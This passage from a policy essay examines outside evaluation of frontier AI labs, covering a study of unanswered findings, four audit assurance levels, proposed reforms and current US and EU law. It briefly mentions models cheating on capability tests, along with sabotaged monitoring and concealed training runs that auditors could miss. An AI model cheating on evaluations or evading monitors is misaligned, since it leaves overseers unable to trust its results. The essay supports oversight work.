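The researchers collected 449 reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings in them. They kept 211 that were unfavourable, were based on tests or other observations, and concerned an identifiable model or developer. Each also had to describe something that might be a credible safety hazard under the labs' own published policies. Of these, 179 met the criteria for significant risk they had set beforehand.

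They then checked whether the company had publicly documented a specific fix, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and linked it to the finding. For 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%, they found no such response in proportion to the risk. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings in some documented way, but only one case involved binding action.

A missing public response doesn't prove that a lab did nothing. The lab may have fixed the problem quietly to avoid helping attackers, or found the same problem in its own tests and credited those. Under the Belfer Center rule, a fix like the one OpenAI made to GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio's warning counts only if the company publicly attributes it to the outsider. If labs had quietly fixed half of the 154 significant findings without a qualifying public response, they would have acted on 57% of all significant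 findings instead of 14%.

The count also leaves out findings that testers reported only in private, which labs may be more willing to act on. One of the four researchers, Stephen Casper, had already co-written two papers, cited earlier, that argue for deeper outside access. The study still shows that the public usually can't tell whether a warning led to a fix.

Requiring labs to respond to evaluators' findings would help with this. The researchers compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up. For instance, a lab might have 30 days to say what it had changed or why it disagreed, after which the evaluator would test again. This would also give the lab a fair chance to rebut a mistaken finding.

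### Four levels of assurance

What an outside check can establish depends on how much it relies on the lab's honesty. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe this. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Time and cost | What the lab provides | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off, and a little internal information | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, and any deliberate concealment |
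| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of logs, computing records and staff interviews | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; possibly several million dollars a year | Full access to the models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Sabotaged monitoring, or collusion between several parties |
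| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; possibly several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, and facilities open to inspection at short notice | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, auditors test the model themselves but take the company's word for most other things. At AAL-2, they repeat a sample of the lab's own tests to check that it ran them as described and didn't report only the favourable results. They also check that the model they have is the one the company has deployed. That check could have revealed that AISI's first report on Mythos described a weaker version than the one Anthropic's partners were using.

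An AAL-3 audit covers the whole company for years. Auditors follow training runs and release decisions as they happen, and compare the computing power the company used with the training it disclosed. A large gap could mean the company trained a model it didn't disclose. Someone other than the company must pay the auditors.

AAL-4 is for cases where the lab may be trying to deceive the auditors. The same company would be checked by several independently chosen teams that have nothing in common that could mislead them all. They would make surprise inspections, offer rewards to whistleblowers who report hidden computing power, and take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues borrow the idea from arms control and suggest that the United States and China might one day need such audits to check each other's compliance with an agreement.

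In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, though both might be possible in 2027 with heavy investment. They recommended AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. SecureBio's four days with Astra fell short of even AAL-1. METR's recent work inside Anthropic comes closer to AAL-2, but it doesn't reach AAL-3 because METR can't see the models' design.

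Many claims about dangerous capabilities need no more than an AAL-2 audit. To check OpenAI's claim that Astra broke a hardened browser, for example, an auditor could repeat the attack. A claim that a lab has no secret, more dangerous model is much harder to check, because the auditor has to search the whole company.

### Seven reforms and the problems they address

A legal right of access would stop labs from deciding whether, when and how outsiders test their models. The European Union's code of practice already calls for "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify what this means in practice. The federal framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June would give evaluators the lab's most capable models, unredacted reports and reasonable answers to their questions. It would also let a government agency seek penalties if the evaluator had too little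 time or access. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should draw an adverse conclusion when a lab refuses access without a good reason, as they would under financial auditing standards.

Deeper access also gives outsiders more to leak or lose. RUSI's *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), based on work with 39 experts, matches types of access to their security risks and suggests ways to reduce those risks, such as having auditors work at the lab on monitored computers. Anthropic and AISI have tried software that lets each side keep its secrets during a test, though only on small systems not in commercial use.

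Researchers who have no agreement with a lab need a legal safe harbour that protects them when they test models in good faith. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, AI companies often block safety research through their terms of service or suspend researchers who report flaws. A safe harbour would cost little and would help the academics who depend least on the labs.

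Pooled or public funding would make evaluators less dependent on any one lab's money. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards. The labs ran 68% of them internally, and a few donors, companies and governments paid for much of the rest. Anthropic's framework suggests government money or a common industry fund. With a common fund, an evaluator could upset one lab without losing its income, but the labs as a group might still prefer lenient evaluators. Public money avoids that problem but exposes evaluators to political pressure. Tech Policy Press's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that even CAISI is not independent of industry influence, and calls for research capacity outside the industry.

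Changing how evaluators are paid won't fully solve the problem if labs can still choose who tests them. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may look for the most lenient evaluator. In its framework, it suggests that agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their published reasoning and, in high-stakes cases, randomly assign the top-rated ones to labs.

Who chooses the evaluator could affect how much its confirmation should persuade a reader. In the earlier worked example, confirmation by an independent tester raised the reader's belief in the danger from 39% to 85%, but confirmation by a tester that tends to echo the lab raised it only to 50%. Suppose there are five licensed evaluators, one of which echoes the labs. If the lab chooses, a wary reader should assume it hired that one and raise their belief only to 50%. If an agency chooses at random, the reader should raise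 it to 75%, even without knowing which evaluator was picked.

Publication rights would stop labs from hiding unwelcome results. Under Anthropic's framework, evaluators could generally publish anything except trade secrets and security information, including complaints about the lab's conduct. Evaluators would also say whether the lab's redactions were appropriate and whether they mattered. The framework asks labs to make their own risk reports clear enough for the public to reach roughly the conclusion it would reach with all the evidence. METR's November assessment would not have met that standard, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Where secrecy is justified, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors give the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators.

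A second team can catch an honest mistake by the first. In the worked example, confirmation by another independent tester would raise the reader's belief from 85% to 98%. But if the second team used the same faulty test, or the same wrong version of the model, its agreement would add almost no evidence. Many evaluators share donors, former employers and methods, so whoever commissions the second test should choose a team that works differently.

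Registering tests in advance would stop labs and evaluators from changing the rules after seeing the scores. Before testing, the evaluator would record the tasks, token budget, number of tries, treatment of cheating and pass mark. METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol that the treatment of cheating alone can change an estimate from 11 hours to more than 270. The evaluator could publish only a cryptographic commitment to the plan, as Anthropic did for unpatched flaws, so that the lab couldn't train its model for the test. A public register would also reveal tests whose results never appeared. Evaluators would still need to follow up surprises, but they could label those tests as unplanned.

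### What does the law require now?

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. Providers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework for managing severe risks.

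California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to cover models they use only internally. Developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The paper scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Many frameworks used phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate", which make it hard to show that a company has broken a commitment.

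New York has a similar law. Amodei wrote in June that both states require frameworks and system cards, and that Anthropic's proposals would also require regular risk reports and reviews by independent evaluators. The state laws therefore give outsiders more information but no general right to test the models.

The federal government relies mostly on voluntary agreements. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to set up internal safety controls and a team to check them, use an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

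The White House's AI safety accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. It also sets no common testing method and appoints no government auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each lab can therefore hire its own evaluator, agree with them on the test and keep the result private.

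Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds, according to a review for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strong action on AI risk. Axios describes the review in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

In August, the government finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but had not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The large companies had agreed to it at a White House meeting. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that smaller labs objected to the secrecy. A small lab can't prepare for a test it hasn't seen, so a secret framework could favour large labs even if every test is fair.

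A voluntary review can also work like a licence. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and released it broadly after the administration gave what Axios called a green light. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that this made government approval a formal part of releasing frontier models.

### What might Congress add?

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department license independent organisations to assess AI companies, with requirements that depend on a company's revenue and resources. The commerce secretary could suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). An older bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would put compulsory testing under the Department of Energy. It would apply to developers above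 a threshold of computing power, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

Under Amodei's November proposals, government agencies or licensed outsiders would run compulsory tests. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the government could block a model's training or use if its abilities passed certain limits without matching improvements in safeguards. Labs would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors. Anthropic plans to try a wait of 14 days.

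These proposals give states more power than the bill Anthropic circulated in October. States could pass stricter rules, and a lab that followed the federal rules would still be liable for harm. Some critics still think the proposals are too weak. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

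None of these proposals is law, and a strong bill would be hard to pass. After the November elections, Wiblin wrote in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to reach a final vote. But overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin saw better prospects for narrower measures, such as compulsory incident reports and whistleblower protection.

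### Would compulsory testing become a "DMV for AI"?

In August 2026 David Sacks compared a federal AI regulator to the DMV, the state motor vehicle offices many Americans associate with long waits. He warned that it would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). He also argued that it would hold America back while China adopted no such limits, and repeated his charge of regulatory capture.

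Delaying a release is expensive for a lab. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by the policy analyst Dean Ball, explains that labs recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. A delay would do less damage if every competitor had to wait equally long, but foreign developers might not have to.

Queues can also grow quickly when testers are nearly at capacity. Suppose one team needs four weeks for each model, and models arrive at random. With six or seven models a year, the team is busy half the time, and the average model waits two weeks before testing starts. With 11 or 12, it is busy 90% of the time, and the average wait is 18 weeks. A modest rise in releases could therefore cause serious delays at an agency that seemed to have enough staff. CAISI had only about 30 staff in August.

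Sacks cited the Chinese model Kimi K3's strong performance to argue against approval requirements, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). But Kimi K3 trailed the best American models by so much in the British and American cyber tests that delaying releases a few weeks for testing would probably not have ended the United States' lead in cyber capabilities, though a delay of several months might have.

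Kahn replies that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though food safety rules favour large chains. This is a good answer to the idea that regulation always destroys competition, but restaurants don't need government approval for each new dish. Kahn also points out that China has stricter rules than America on labelling AI-generated content, but those rules don't delay model releases, so they don't address Sacks's worry about queues.

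Exempting small companies is a better answer to the charge of protecting incumbents. An AAL-2 audit costing $1 million would take 2% of revenue from a company that earns $50 million a year, but Anthropic's framework would exempt a company that size unless it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Amodei says Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow the leading companies and help smaller competitors. But dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and Anthropic says in the framework that a threshold based on what models can do may then make sense. Under such a threshold, small companies with dangerous models would lose their exemption, so they might need help paying for tests.

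Testing deadlines would limit delays, but they could also make the test meaningless. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a plan from OpenAI under which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a lab could go ahead if the test wasn't finished in time, so the strength of the requirement would depend on CAISI's staff and equipment. A lab could also shorten the test by supplying access late. To prevent this, the testing period should start only when the tester has the right model and the information it needs, and any missed deadline should be made public.

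Several competing evaluators would shorten the wait for testing and keep any single office from controlling every release. But if labs could choose their evaluator, evaluators might compete by being quick and lenient. Assigning evaluators at random would keep the extra capacity without giving them a reason to please the labs, so the two reforms work best together.

### Which reforms reduce both false alarms and capture?

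A reform can make danger claims more accurate and still protect large labs, or make the market fairer without improving the tests. The table shows each reform's likely effects.

| Reform | Effect on false alarms | Effect on capture |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour for outside researchers | More people can challenge a claim | Reduces labs' control over who tests |
| Random assignment of evaluators | Labs can't pick a tester who tends to agree | Reduces it, if the agency assigning them is fair |
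| Registered tests and publication rights | Labs can't choose a flattering test or hide a contrary result | Reduces it, because outsiders can compare how labs are treated |
| Pooled or public funding | Weakens the incentive to agree with a lab | Reduces dependence on one lab, but not on the industry or government |
| A second team for major claims | Catches mistakes by the first | Little, unless small companies have to pay |
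| A legal right of access | Lets outsiders repeat the lab's own tests | Depends on which companies the law covers |
| Power to block a model | None by itself | Could increase it if officials can favour some companies |

The safe harbour is the easiest place to start, because it needs no new agency and imposes no testing costs on small companies. Random assignment, registered tests and publication rights would do more to help outsiders check claims about models that the public can't use. They would also help to catch false assurances that a model is safe.

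If an agency could block models, labs would have a much stronger reason to influence the evaluators. Anthropic's framework includes several protections, such as requiring a court's approval and limiting the agency to listed violations, but one of those violations is an evaluator's finding that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. Whether a lab may sell its main product could then depend on an evaluator's judgement, so labs would have a strong interest in who gets a licence to evaluate. Brundage and colleagues suggest an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees company auditors, which could withdraw accreditation from evaluators who did poor work. Its leaders would need to be as independent of the labs as the evaluators they supervised.
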